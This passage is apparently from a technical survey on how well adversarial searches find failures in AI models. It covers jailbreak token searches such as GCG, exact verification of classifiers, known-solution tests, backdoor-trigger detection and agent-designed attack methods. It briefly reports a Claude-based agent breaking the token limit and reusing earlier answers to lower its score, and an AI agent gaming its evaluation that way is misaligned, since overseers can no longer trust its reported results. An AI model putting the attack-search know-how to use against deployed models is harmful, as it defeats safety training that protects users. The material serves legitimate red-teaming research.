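If the token step comes first, the result depends only on the starting value of d, and the search reaches the global optimum about 55% of the time when d is drawn at random. If the sound step comes first, the result depends only on the starting token. For example, a search that starts at (A, 0.9) would reach loss 0 by changing the token first, but optimizing the sound first moves d to 0, where B no longer has an advantage.

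Smaller sound steps give intermediate results. Suppose each sound step moves d by 0.1, as a normalized gradient step of that size would, and the program takes one sound step before each token step. Starting from token A, it reaches the global optimum if d begins above about 0.55. With five sound steps before each token step, d must begin above about 0.95, and with six the search always fails. Optimizing the sound more thoroughly makes the result worse here because the program is optimizing it for the wrong token.

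### Why a joint local optimum adds so little

The point (A, 0) also meets the stricter [cat-cont] definition, which requires that no combined change of token and sound within some small radius lowers the loss. With token B, the lowest loss within radius r of d = 0 is 4 − 4r, which is below 2 only if r is greater than 0.5, so (A, 0) passes for any radius up to 0.5. CatMADS's definition and De Marchi's both require only that some positive radius works, so (A, 0) is a joint local optimum under both.

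This holds for any blockwise optimum that is strict in the text, meaning that every change of text alone makes the loss higher, provided the loss is continuous in the sound. Suppose a search has stopped at string s* and sound change d*, where the loss is L*. With the string fixed at s*, no sound within some distance r₀ of d* has a lower loss. With the sound fixed at d*, every other string has a loss above L*. The proof takes three steps:

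1. There are finitely many strings, so one of the others comes closest to L*. Call its margin g. Every other string has a loss of at least L* + g at d*, and g is greater than zero.
2. Because the loss is continuous, each of the other strings has some distance from d* within which its loss changes by less than g. Let r be the smallest of these distances and r₀. It is greater than zero because there are finitely many of them.
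3. At any permitted sound within r of d*, every other string still has a loss above L*, and s* has a loss of at least L*. No combined change within that radius lowers the loss.

The proof covers every possible string, so it applies to De Marchi's definition as well as to any smaller neighbourhood. If the loss of every other string changes by at most K per unit of sound change, r can be as large as g/K, provided g/K is at most r₀. In the example, g is 2 and K is 4, so the radius is 0.5, as found above. If token B had a loss of 2.01 − 4d, the margin g would be 0.01 and the radius only 0.0025. The point (A, 0) would still be a joint local optimum, but changing the token and making a very small change to the sound would improve on it.

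Audet and colleagues use a similar argument in their convergence analysis, but they assume only that the loss at the neighbouring category is upper semicontinuous. The loss could then drop suddenly as soon as the numerical variables move, so a much lower loss could lie arbitrarily close. Full continuity rules this out. Networks built from the usual operations are continuous in a numerical input, although a speech model that first converted sound into discrete codes would not be.

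It also matters that A's loss is strictly lower than B's at d = 0. If token B had a loss of 2 − 2d, the two would tie there, and switching to B with any increase in d would lower the loss. De Marchi gives an example of such a tie. The loss is u², z is 0 or 1, and u must lie between z and z + 1. At u = 1 and z = 1, u can't fall while z stays at 1, and changing z to 0 leaves the loss at 1. Changing z to 0 and u to 0.9 lowers it to 0.81. Each variable is optimal with the other held fixed, but the point is not a local minimizer for any radius.

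In CatMADS's theory, the extended poll is needed only when a neighbouring category has exactly the same loss as the solution. If the neighbour's loss is strictly higher, continuity already guarantees the [cat-cont] property. Exact ties should be rare when a large model computes the losses, so for text and sound, going from [cat, cont] to [cat-cont] adds almost nothing to what a red team can claim.

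The neighbourhood of a whole-number variable can't shrink below one step. If d could only be 0 or 1, a joint neighbourhood of (A, 0) would have to include (B, 1), and (A, 0) would no longer qualify as a minimum. This is why CatMADS has separate kinds of minimum for categories and whole numbers.

### Re-optimizing the sound after a token change

The extended poll is more useful in practice than its role in the theory suggests, because it can move well outside a small radius. From (A, 0), it could switch to token B, even though that raises the loss to 4, and then improve the sound. With steps of 0.2 in d, the loss would fall to 3.2, then 2.4, then 1.6. Since 1.6 is below the original loss of 2, the program would adopt the new point, and further continuous polls would take it to (B, 1).

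The usual tolerance would prevent this. With a current loss of 2, the 5% rule allows a temporary increase to 2.1. Switching to B doubles the loss to 4, so CatMADS would reject the switch before testing any other value of d. It would accept the switch only with a tolerance of at least 100%. The rule also depends on where zero lies on the loss scale. Adding 38 to every loss would leave the shape of the problem unchanged, but the switch would then raise the loss from 40 to 42. That is an increase of exactly 5%, so CatMADS would consider it.

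A threshold set at a fixed percentage of the log-probability loss that red teams use becomes stricter as the search succeeds. When the target phrase has a probability of one in a million, a 5% threshold allows a text change that halves the probability. When the probability is 50%, the same threshold allows a drop only to about 48%.

CatMADS would probably avoid the trap in this small example because it samples the space before it starts polling. Only points with token B and d above 0.5 have a loss below 2, and they make up a quarter of the space. Ten independent random samples would include at least one of them about 94% of the time, and the search would then start from a point that leads to the global optimum. But in a space with 10^100 strings, the good region may be far too small for random sampling to find.

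Slopes don't reveal the move either. Let z be 0 for token A and 1 for token B, and write the loss as (1 − z)(2 + d²) + z(4 − 4d). At (A, 0) the slope is 0 for d and 2 for z, so a straight-line estimate of the loss at (B, 1) is 4, but the actual loss is 0. De Marchi's first-order test would accept (A, 0) even with a radius of 1, although the global optimum is within that radius. The estimate leaves out the terms that contain both d and z, which matter only when the two change together. GCG's shortlist has the same weakness because it is based on estimates of how well each token would do with the current sound.

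A more reliable comparison would give each token the best sound available for it. Token A would then score 2 and token B would score 0, so the search would choose B from any starting point. This still does not guarantee a global optimum for longer strings. If AA, AB, BA and BB scored 2, 3, 3 and 0 with the best sound for each, a search that swaps one token at a time would still stop at AA.

Taking 50 sound steps after each of the 512 swaps that Zou and colleagues tested at each step would also add 25,600 gradient computations to every token step. The 5% rule is meant to limit this kind of extra computation, but in the two-token example it does so by rejecting the only token change available.

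## An exact search of image classifiers, and what a gradient search had missed

A red team may know that its search stopped at a local optimum without knowing how many failures it missed. Measuring how many requires a problem small enough for a complete search to finish, so that researchers have the right answer for every input. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran a complete search on small image classifiers. For each test image, they determined whether any permitted change to the pixels would make the network misclassify it, then compared the answers with PGD's results on the same networks.

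Most of these networks classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a permitted change alters each pixel's brightness by at most ε. The input is entirely continuous, but the exact search works in a mixed space because it adds discrete variables that record which of the network's internal units are on.

### From a ReLU unit to linear constraints

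The networks consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU takes a number x and outputs y = max(x, 0), so it passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Weighted sums are already linear, but the ReLU has a kink at zero. Suppose we know that x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues described the kink exactly with one binary variable, a, and four linear constraints:

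y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0

If a is 0, the last two constraints force y to be 0, and the second then requires x to be zero or negative. If a is 1, the first two force y to equal x, and the fourth then requires x to be zero or positive. So a indicates whether the unit is off or on.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier adds the limits on the pixels and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution gives the pixel values of an image that the network misclassifies. If there is no solution, the network classifies every permitted version of the image correctly.

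### Removing most of the binary variables

With 4,804 binary variables, a solver could have to search 2^4,804 combinations of on and off units. But most units don't need a binary variable. If the upper bound u on a unit's input x is zero or negative, the unit is always off and its output y is 0. If the lower bound l is zero or positive, the unit is always on and y equals x. The verifier therefore spends most of its time calculating these bounds before the main search begins.

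The quickest way to bound a unit's value is interval arithmetic, which adds up the best and worst cases of each input to the unit. It treats those inputs as independent, so its bounds become loose in deeper layers. If two units always have equal values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1. Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Tjeng and colleagues used it only where interval arithmetic had left a unit's state undecided.

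In a network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, an average of only 121 units per image remained undecided. For over 95% of images, the solver didn't have to branch. The average image took 3.5 seconds, and the full test set took about ten hours on eight processors. The average time per image rose to 58 seconds when the researchers calculated the bounds over all possible images instead of only the permitted changes to the image being tested.

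Training method affects these times more than network size does. A second network with the same architecture, trained against PGD attacks, had 546 undecided units and took 136 seconds per image. A much larger network with 107,496 ReLUs, which classifies small colour photographs, took 15 seconds.

### Branch and bound with two units

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how the search ends. Let the change to the input be a single number d between −1 and 1. The margin, which is the right class's score minus the wrong one's, is

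m = 0.5 + max(d, 0) − 8·max(d − 0.8, 0)

The network fails wherever m is negative. Both units can be off or on in this range, so both need a binary variable.

1. The solver first lets the binary variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy but inexact. The lowest margin is then −0.3, at d = 0. The true margin there is 0.5, so this is not a failure, but a negative bound can't rule one out elsewhere.
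2. It branches on the second unit. If that unit is off, d is at most 0.8 and the margin is at least 0.5. This branch contains no failure.
3. If the second unit is on, d lies between 0.8 and 1, and the margin falls to −0.1 at d = 1. The solver has found a failing input.

If the 8 in the formula were a 7, the lowest margins in the two branches would be 0.5 and 0.1, and the same steps would prove that the network never fails. If d could change by at most 0.7, the second unit would always be off, and the solver could complete its proof without branching.

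PGD does poorly on this network. The margin is flat when d is negative, so there is no slope to follow. Between 0 and 0.8 the margin rises with d, so PGD lowers d and moves away from the failure. It succeeds only if it starts above 0.8, as 10% of random starts do.

### How much PGD missed

Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact answers for every test image on four networks with the same architecture, each trained to resist changes of a different size. The error rates in the table include images that a network misclassifies even when unchanged. The last column excludes those images and gives the share of the remaining vulnerable images for which PGD found no failure.

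| Limit ε | Plain test error | Error PGD found | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

PGD's null results were wrong far more often at the larger limit. At a limit of 0.1, PGD found nothing on 95.89% of the images, and only about one in 355 of those null results was wrong. At 0.4, it found nothing on 60.78%, and about one in six of those was wrong. A red team could not have learned this from PGD's output alone.

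The solver did not always finish. On another network, with a single layer of 500 ReLUs, it reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the images. That network's exact error is therefore known only to be between 14.36% and 30.81%, while PGD had found 11.51%. A complete search that runs out of time can't rule out an error, just as an incomplete search can't, although a longer run can still settle more cases.

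More recent results suggest that the gap depends heavily on the network. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a deliberately simple entrant that looks for failures with PGD alone. It found 38 of the 47 violations that the best tools found on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each, and all 33 on two much larger image classifiers.

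### Why the misses cluster near the limit

For each vulnerable image, the exact search can also find the smallest change that causes a failure. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the images by the size of this change. PGD nearly always succeeded when the size was well below the limit, but its success rate fell sharply as the size approached the limit.

Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only from starting points that lead downhill to a failure. When a small change is enough to cause a failure, failures tend to fill more of the permitted region, so more starting points lead to them. In the two-unit network, the smallest change that causes a failure is 0.986 and the limit is 1, so failures occupy only a thin region at the edge. If the limit were 2, failures would extend from 0.986 to 2, and 30% of random starts would reach them.

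The researchers used one random start per image for this comparison, so restarts would probably recover some of the misses. If each start has a 10% chance of finding the failure, 22 starts would find it about 90% of the time, but if the chance is one in a million, reaching 90% would take about 2.3 million starts. A red team doesn't know the chance in advance. Tjeng and colleagues also point out that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network so that most of its failures lie close to the limit, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

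### The case for trusting PGD

Mądry and colleagues were more optimistic. Their many restarts of PGD had ended at similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better points. If so, a network that resists PGD would also resist the other attacks of this kind. They compared this with cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against opponents with limited computing power. In support, they reported that networks trained against PGD also withstood a wide range of other attacks.

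The exact results don't refute this conjecture, because the mixed-integer solver is not a gradient attack. But they show that the conjecture would be too weak to justify a claim that no failure exists. Search end points with similar losses can also have different outcomes. A two-class classifier makes a mistake once the loss for the right class exceeds 0.69, because the probability of that class is then below one half. End points with losses of 0.66 and 0.70 would look almost the same on a chart, but only the second is a failure.

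Mądry and colleagues made their strongest claims about networks trained against PGD, and the networks with the largest gaps in the table had not been trained that way. Tjeng and colleagues tested two that had, both at a limit of 0.1. PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable images on the smaller network. On the larger one it missed between 3% and 50%, a wide range because the exact search timed out on many images.

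### A theorem in favour of gradient search

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that gradient search almost always succeeds on one family of networks. The weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, and each layer is much narrower than the one before. The network has a single output, whose sign gives the class. For any fixed nonzero input x of n numbers, following the gradient flips the sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, up to a logarithmic factor, with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. For an image with 784 pixels, ‖x‖/√n is one twenty-eighth of ‖x‖, the image's length as a vector.

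The proof scales the input so that its length is √n, and then shows three things:

1. The output at x is unlikely to be larger than about √(ln n) in either direction.
2. Within a distance of x proportional to √(ln n), the slope of the output never falls below some positive constant. Moving that far turns off only a few of the units that were clearly on, and because the layers shrink, the remaining units still give the input enough influence over the output.
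3. A path that keeps following a slope of at least that size therefore carries the output past zero before it leaves this neighbourhood.

The second step rules out flat stretches like the one for negative d in the two-unit network. The theorem helps explain why gradient attacks so often work on networks not trained to resist them. In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham also found nearby failures for most of 1,000 MNIST images on trained networks. Those networks had 100 units in every hidden layer, so their layers didn't shrink as the theorem requires.

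The theorem doesn't help a red team interpret a search that finds no failure. It predicts that gradient search will find one, so if it doesn't, the network probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions or the permitted change is too small. Developers who train a network for robustness deliberately move its weights away from random ones. The theorem also uses total distance across all pixels, while Tjeng and colleagues limited the change to each pixel separately. Nor does it guarantee that the failure found is the nearest.

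### What certainty costs a search that only tests points

The mixed-integer verifier uses the network's weights, so it can check whole regions of inputs at once. A search that only tests individual inputs and records their losses takes far more computation to reach the same certainty, even if the loss can't change abruptly.

Suppose a loss has n variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and is Lipschitz with constant K, meaning that moving every variable by at most r changes the loss by at most K·r. Dividing each variable's range into p equal parts gives p^n boxes. If a program tests fewer than p^n points, at least one box has no tested point inside it. Even if every test returns a loss of 0, the true loss could have a dip in that box, K/(2p) deep at the centre and rising to 0 at the faces. The test results would be the same if the loss were 0 everywhere, so the program's estimate of the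 minimum may be wrong by K/(2p). Computing gradients doesn't help, because with a slightly narrower dip the gradients at all the tested points would be zero too.

For a loss with K = 1 and n variables, guaranteeing an error below 0.05 takes at least 10^n tests. A computer that runs a billion tests a second would need ten seconds for ten variables and about 3,200 years for 20. One second of sound has 16,000 variables, so it would take at least 10^16,000 tests.

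This is a worst case over all Lipschitz functions, and a particular speech model may be much easier to search. But a red team can't assume that unless it knows something about the model beyond the losses it has sampled.

A related theorem covers searches that run forever. It applies to any method, deterministic or random, that chooses each new point from the earlier points and their values. Such a method is sure to approach the global optimum of every Lipschitz function if and only if its points become dense, meaning that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the region. The theorem first appeared in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), and Serré, Kalogeratos and Vayatis (2025) checked a proof of it by computer in *A Unifying Framework for Global Optimization*.

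The proof again relies on a region hidden from the search. If a search may stay out of some ball forever, we can alter the function inside that ball to put the optimum there. The search behaves as before until it enters the ball, so it may never find the new optimum. The same argument works for continuous functions in general. According to *Distributed Bayesian* (2020), Törn and Žilinskas had already shown in 1989 that Bayesian optimization, which uses a statistical model of the loss to choose its next test, must sample densely to guarantee finding the optimum.

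A single PGD run that converges doesn't meet this condition. PGD with endless random restarts does, but the theorem doesn't specify how many restarts are enough. Even 100,000 starting points are sparse in the space of 784-pixel images. Halving the ranges of just 17 pixels divides that space into 131,072 boxes, so some must contain no starting point.

### When some variables are whole numbers

Reading the formula doesn't always make an exact search possible either. If the variables can be any whole numbers, however large, no algorithm can find the global minimum of every function. This follows from a proof, completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970, that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a whole-number solution. If we move everything to one side of the equation and square it, the result has a minimum of 0 exactly when a solution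 exists, so an algorithm that always found the minimum would also decide whether the equation has a solution.

This result does not apply to a search over text and sound, because the variables in that search are bounded. For bounded problems with continuous variables, solvers use spatial branch and bound, which splits the variables' ranges. *A graphical framework for global optimization of mixed-integer nonlinear programs* (Davarnia, Kiaghadi and Qiu, 2024) gives a version that is guaranteed to converge to a global optimum. It also reports that leading solvers still reject some kinds of function, including certain hyperbolic ones, and calculate only weak bounds for others.

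Bounded problems can still be extremely hard. One benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe turns logical formulas into small ReLU networks, so that a network has a failing input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. Every known algorithm for finding such an assignment takes exponential time in the worst case. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore solve these formulas quickly too.

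Exact search is often much easier in practice than in the worst case. If an image leaves 121 units undecided, those units have about 2.7 × 10^36 possible on-off combinations. Tjeng and colleagues' solver examined an average of only two branches per image on that network, though other networks may not be as easy.

### How far complete verifiers reach

The leading verifiers now compute linear upper and lower bounds through the network on graphics processors and branch where the bounds are too loose, instead of handing the whole problem to a general solver. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool of this type, α,β-CROWN, won in 2025. It won again in 2026, settling 3,164 of 3,373 cases on the main problems. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with an AI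 coding tool, so the field may now move faster.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters that was also used in 2025. Its 18 cases range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. To reach its total score, the winner must have settled at least some of these cases, by proof or counterexample.

However, a network's size alone poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. The competition's transformer image classifiers, which share their architecture with language models, have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers cut them to two or three layers to make verification feasible. Even on conventional image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second time limit on 2,994 of 60,000 checks.

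Verifiers also produce errors. The 2026 organisers judged 94 results from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN to be wrong or to lack a valid counterexample. To catch false proofs, the competition includes networks with hidden failures that are hard to find with PGD, much as researchers test text searches on problems with known solutions.

The benchmark closest to red-teaming a chat model checks whether a classifier recognizes questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the classifier that reads those numbers, a network with about 4,000 parameters, and proves that it gives the right answer for every list within a box. The proof does not cover the language model or any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

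Neither competition report describes a complete verification of a speech-language model. The 2026 competition included 50 cases for a network labelled "multimodal", but the organisers had not yet received a description of it. Zou and colleagues compared search methods on Vicuna-7B, a text-only model with about seven billion parameters. That is about 50 times as many as VGG-16 has and more than 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers has.

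## Testing text searches on problems with a known solution, 2023 and 2026

Nobody can run a complete search on a model the size of Vicuna-7B, so a red team has no list of right answers to check its results against. In a known-solution test, the team checks the search itself by running it on a problem that is known to have a solution. If the search finds nothing, the model's robustness can't be the reason, so either the method was too weak or someone made a mistake in running it.

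### Planting failures in image classifiers

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, built such a test for image classifiers whose developers claimed to have made them robust. For each image, it works as follows:

1. The program draws random altered versions of the image, some well inside the permitted limit and others exactly at it.
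2. It runs them all through the network up to the last layer.
3. It trains a new last layer to separate the two groups without error.
4. It runs the developers' original search on the new classifier.

The unaltered image is in the same class as the points well inside the limit, so every point at the limit is a permitted change that flips the answer, and a sound search should find one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images, and the searches originally used to test 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One succeeded on only 4% of images because its code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After the researchers fixed that and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the search succeeded on every image, and the accuracy of the real defence under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

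Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since two flawed searches passed. One passed because the planted failures were too easy to find. Random guessing found them more than 75% of the time. The other used a working method, but its developers had applied it wrongly. It tried to move each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the true class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test classifiers made no mistakes on unaltered images, so the test couldn't reveal this error.

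Some searches were useful even though they failed the test. Improved searches broke four defences while still scoring below 95%. A red team can therefore accept any failure that a weak search finds, but it has little reason to trust that search when it finds nothing.

### Rare outputs from GPT-2

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) brought tests with known solutions to text after two token searches mostly failed on Vicuna, a chat model with safety training. ARCA replaces tokens one position at a time, while GBDA searches over continuous mixtures of tokens before choosing real ones. With 30 free tokens, ARCA drew toxic words from Vicuna in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. ARCA's success rate had reached 84% on GPT-2, an older model without safety training. The low rates on Vicuna could mean that the model was robust or that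 the searches were too weak to find inputs that would work.

The researchers needed outputs that GPT-2 could certainly produce. Picking an output first and then looking for an input that produced it might have gone on indefinitely, so they started with the inputs. They placed token strings in front of short Wikipedia passages and recorded what GPT-2 wrote next, testing up to a million strings per passage where there were too many to try them all. For example, the next word after "Barack" is almost always "Obama", but if the earlier text has opened a bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. They chose the least likely output as the target and fixed its prevalence at one in a million, so that about one string in a million would produce it.

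The targets were harmless, and a search passed if it found any string that produced the required output, even if brute force had found a different one. The researchers made eight sets of tests with 2, 5, 10 or 20 free tokens, then repeated the searches with more tokens than the brute-force solution had needed.

| Free tokens allowed | Tests ARCA passed | Tests GBDA passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
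| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even at a prevalence of one in a million, the searches had many solutions to find. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, which makes about 2.5 billion strings of two tokens and 10^94 strings of 20 tokens. About 2,500 of the two-token strings and 10^88 of the 20-token strings would pass.

These scores would be easier to judge next to those of random guessing with the same number of model runs, as Zimmermann and colleagues recommend. A million random strings would include at least one solution about 63% of the time. Even 256,000, the number of swaps that GCG tested in the run described earlier, would include one about 23% of the time. Without that baseline, ARCA's 11.1% shows that it missed solutions, but not whether its gradients helped it find any.

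Carlini and colleagues concluded that the failure of these searches was not evidence that Vicuna was robust, and conjectured that a better text search would succeed. GCG did so the same year, in Zou and colleagues' tests on a Vicuna model. The figures for ARCA and GBDA are now dated, but they show how a red team could use a known-solution test to learn that its search is too weak before anyone has built a stronger one.

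### Why success with images says little about text

The same researchers then attacked models that accept pictures as well as text. They started PGD from an image of random noise and ran it for up to 500 steps. The attack produced the toxic target every time on all four models they tested. One of these, Mini GPT-4, converts pictures into the internal format of Vicuna, the language model on which the text searches had rarely succeeded.

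The image results are not directly comparable with the text results, because the image tests used models other than GPT-2, targeted toxic phrases instead of rare tokens, and let PGD change the picture by any amount. A successful picture also does not prove that a successful text exists, because a picture can give the language model internal values that no token has. Still, the gap between the image and text results is wide enough to affect how a red team should interpret a joint search.

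A high success rate may come entirely from the continuous part of the search, so it doesn't measure how well the token search works. Suppose that 100 requests are vulnerable, 60 of them through sound alone and 40 only with particular text as well. If the program finds all of the first group and 30% of the second, it finds 72 in total, and all 28 that it misses need text. If a model is hardened against altered sound, the only failures left might be the kind this search tends to miss.

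Carlini and colleagues let PGD change the picture freely, whereas Krishnan and colleagues let each sample of the waveform change by at most 0.001 of full scale. PGD's 100% success rate when it could change the picture freely doesn't show how well it performs under such a tight limit.

### Finding a solution or the original one

Another way to guarantee a solution is to run the model on a secret input and have the search try to recover that input from the output. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 random strings of one to ten tokens on a language model with 33 million parameters. They gave each search the model's scores for every possible next token. Under similar time limits, their own method, SODA, recovered 79.5% of the strings exactly, while PEZ recovered 14.1%, GCG 11.8% and ARCA 10.1%.

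SODA recovered every string of up to three tokens, 98.5% of those with five and 13.6% of those with ten. A method tested on short strings could therefore look much better than it would be on the 20- or 30-token strings that red teams often use.

When the searches had only the output text, without the scores, every method recovered less than 4%. This rate can understate how well the searches work, because many inputs can lead to the same text, and a search that finds a different working input still counts as a failure. With the full scores, different inputs give different results in practice, so only the original input is a correct answer.

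In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organizers trained a model to produce each of 100 target strings in response to ten secret triggers, according to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024). They scored entrants on how closely their triggers resembled the secret ones and on whether those triggers produced the target. These two scores can be far apart. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) reports that the best resemblance scores were about 0.17, while random sentences scored 0.14 through accidental overlaps. The entrants' scores for producing the targets were much higher.

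The result would be poor for an auditor looking for a deliberate backdoor, but a success for a red team that wants any input that makes the model misbehave. For the red team, the planted solution only guarantees that at least one such input exists.

### AI agents and random targets

By 2026 there were dozens of token searches, and their results were hard to compare. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out that new methods are usually tested on different models and settings, often together with other changes, so nobody can tell how much the search itself contributed. They ran 14 methods on jailbreaks, giving each the same amount of computation. This kind of comparison can rank the methods, but it can't show what all of them missed.

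*Claudini*, the project in which AI agents redesigned published attack methods, includes an experiment that comes closer to a known-solution test. The target is a sequence of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and the search controls only 15 tokens in the prompt. A solution should exist because those 15 tokens can hold the whole target plus a short request to repeat it. Random targets have no meaning, so a method can't benefit from tricks that work only on refusals.

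Each attack was limited to 10^17 arithmetic operations, enough to run a model with seven billion parameters about 286,000 times on 25 tokens if the method never computes a gradient. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read the code and results of 33 earlier methods, wrote a new one, tested it on five targets and repeated the cycle. It produced 100 versions, switching to another open model when progress stalled. For comparison, the researchers used a standard tuning program to try 100 settings for each of the 25 best earlier methods.

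On the model Qwen-2.5-7B, the best of those 2,500 tuning trials reached a loss of 1.41. The agent's sixth version beat that, and its 82nd reached 0.12. The paper's formula adds up the losses of the ten target tokens, but these figures appear to be averages per token. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 152,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a loss of 11.9 per token, or 119 in total, and the weakest method ended at about 18. If the figures are averages, the typical probability of each target token rose from about 24% in the best tuning trial to 89% with the agent's 82nd version.

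The advantage was much less even on targets and models that the agent hadn't worked with:

| Model | Best earlier method, tuned or not | Agent's 82nd version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 0.77 |

All these losses come from held-out targets, and the agent never used the last two models during development. The agent's method has an average loss of 1.85 across the five models, against 2.51 for the best single earlier method. The middle column shows the loss of whichever earlier method did best on each model, which averages 2.00. This comparison slightly favors the earlier methods because it picks the best ones after the results are known. Even so, a team that ran several earlier methods on each model would have trailed the agent's method by much less than the tenfold figure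 suggests.

The Llama-2 row is the most useful for a red team. The agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model, yet its method did worse there than GCG with tuned settings. Even a loss of 3.05 corresponds to a typical probability of under 5% per token, so the searches probably failed on most targets. If the argument about repeating the target holds for Llama-2, those failures are due to the searches. However, *Claudini* reports losses here but not the share of targets each method solved, so the experiment gives no miss rate.

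### Old parts and a few new ideas

The agents depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. When the Claude agent started with only GCG, its best loss was 2.12 instead of 0.12, even though it found another published method online. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a best loss of 1.06 with the library and 6.03 without it.

The agents mostly recombined and tuned parts of existing methods. They produced little that was new, and most of it was ways to escape a local optimum. One version changes some of a run's tokens at random when the run stops improving. Another lets a search settle, changes the result slightly, searches again and keeps the new result if it is better. CatMADS's extended poll has a similar purpose.

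The researchers suspect that the set-up held the agents back. Each experiment was a complete attack run, so an agent couldn't easily test part of an idea or see where a search went wrong. The two most successful agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, also independently found the same basic approach, which the researchers think may be a local optimum. Stronger successors to both models have since come out, so newer agents may come up with more new ideas.

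A red team's search is likely to be only as good as the library of methods behind it. A team that starts from GCG alone may stop at a loss much higher than others have already reached.

### When a good score doesn't carry over

The methods developed on random targets also beat tuned earlier methods against a model trained to resist malicious instructions, so some of the improvement was general. The method with the lowest loss in the random-target experiment, which the GPT-5.5 agent found within eight attempts, put the target itself into the starting string. Its loss on held-out targets was 0.04, which confirmed that solutions existed on Qwen. But on the more realistic task, it did worse than the tuned earlier methods. The researchers excluded it from their main comparison.

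In another run, the Claude agent lowered its score by using more tokens than the rules allowed and by restarting from its previous best answer. The gains disappeared on new targets. A team that improves its search on problems with known solutions therefore needs a new set of them for the final test.

The ranking of methods can also reverse from one test to another. In Skapars and colleagues' test, PEZ was slightly better than GCG at recovering inputs. In Zou and colleagues' comparison on harmful strings, GCG usually succeeded and PEZ never did. On *Claudini*'s random targets, the untuned GCG averaged a loss of 4.43, compared with 11.21 for PEZ. A single test therefore can't show how well a method will search in all the others.

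Harmful behaviour may be easier or harder to find than these targets. A chat model that begins to comply usually continues, so the search may need to force only a few tokens. A random sequence gives no such help, because its earlier tokens don't make the later ones more likely. On the other hand, safety training may remove routes that a search would use on a model without it. Carlini and colleagues argued that searches which fail on GPT-2 are unlikely to do better on a safety-trained model. That is a reasonable presumption, but a search that passes on GPT-2 may still fail on a speech model with safety training.

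### A test for text and sound together

There may be no known-solution test on text and sound together. The closest published work appears to be on text and images. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) studied models that answer questions about pictures. Some of the models had a planted backdoor that changed the answer only if the question contained a certain word and the picture contained a certain patch. The researchers searched each model for such a word and patch, and used the lowest loss they reached to judge whether the model had a backdoor.

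The measure of success was how often a backdoored model looked more suspicious than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Searching only the text gave 0.46, searching only the image gave 0.67, and searching both gave 0.92. A search restricted to either the text or the image could barely detect a solution that needed both.

The joint search, however, optimized the output of the object detector that first processed each picture, because the gradients vanished when the researchers tried to optimize a patch in the picture itself. This gave the search so much freedom that it also found combinations that changed the answers of clean models, and the loss for some of those models fell close to zero. A test for speech models should therefore require an actual recording that passes through the whole system. A solution in the model's internal representation of sound might not correspond to any waveform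 within the limit.

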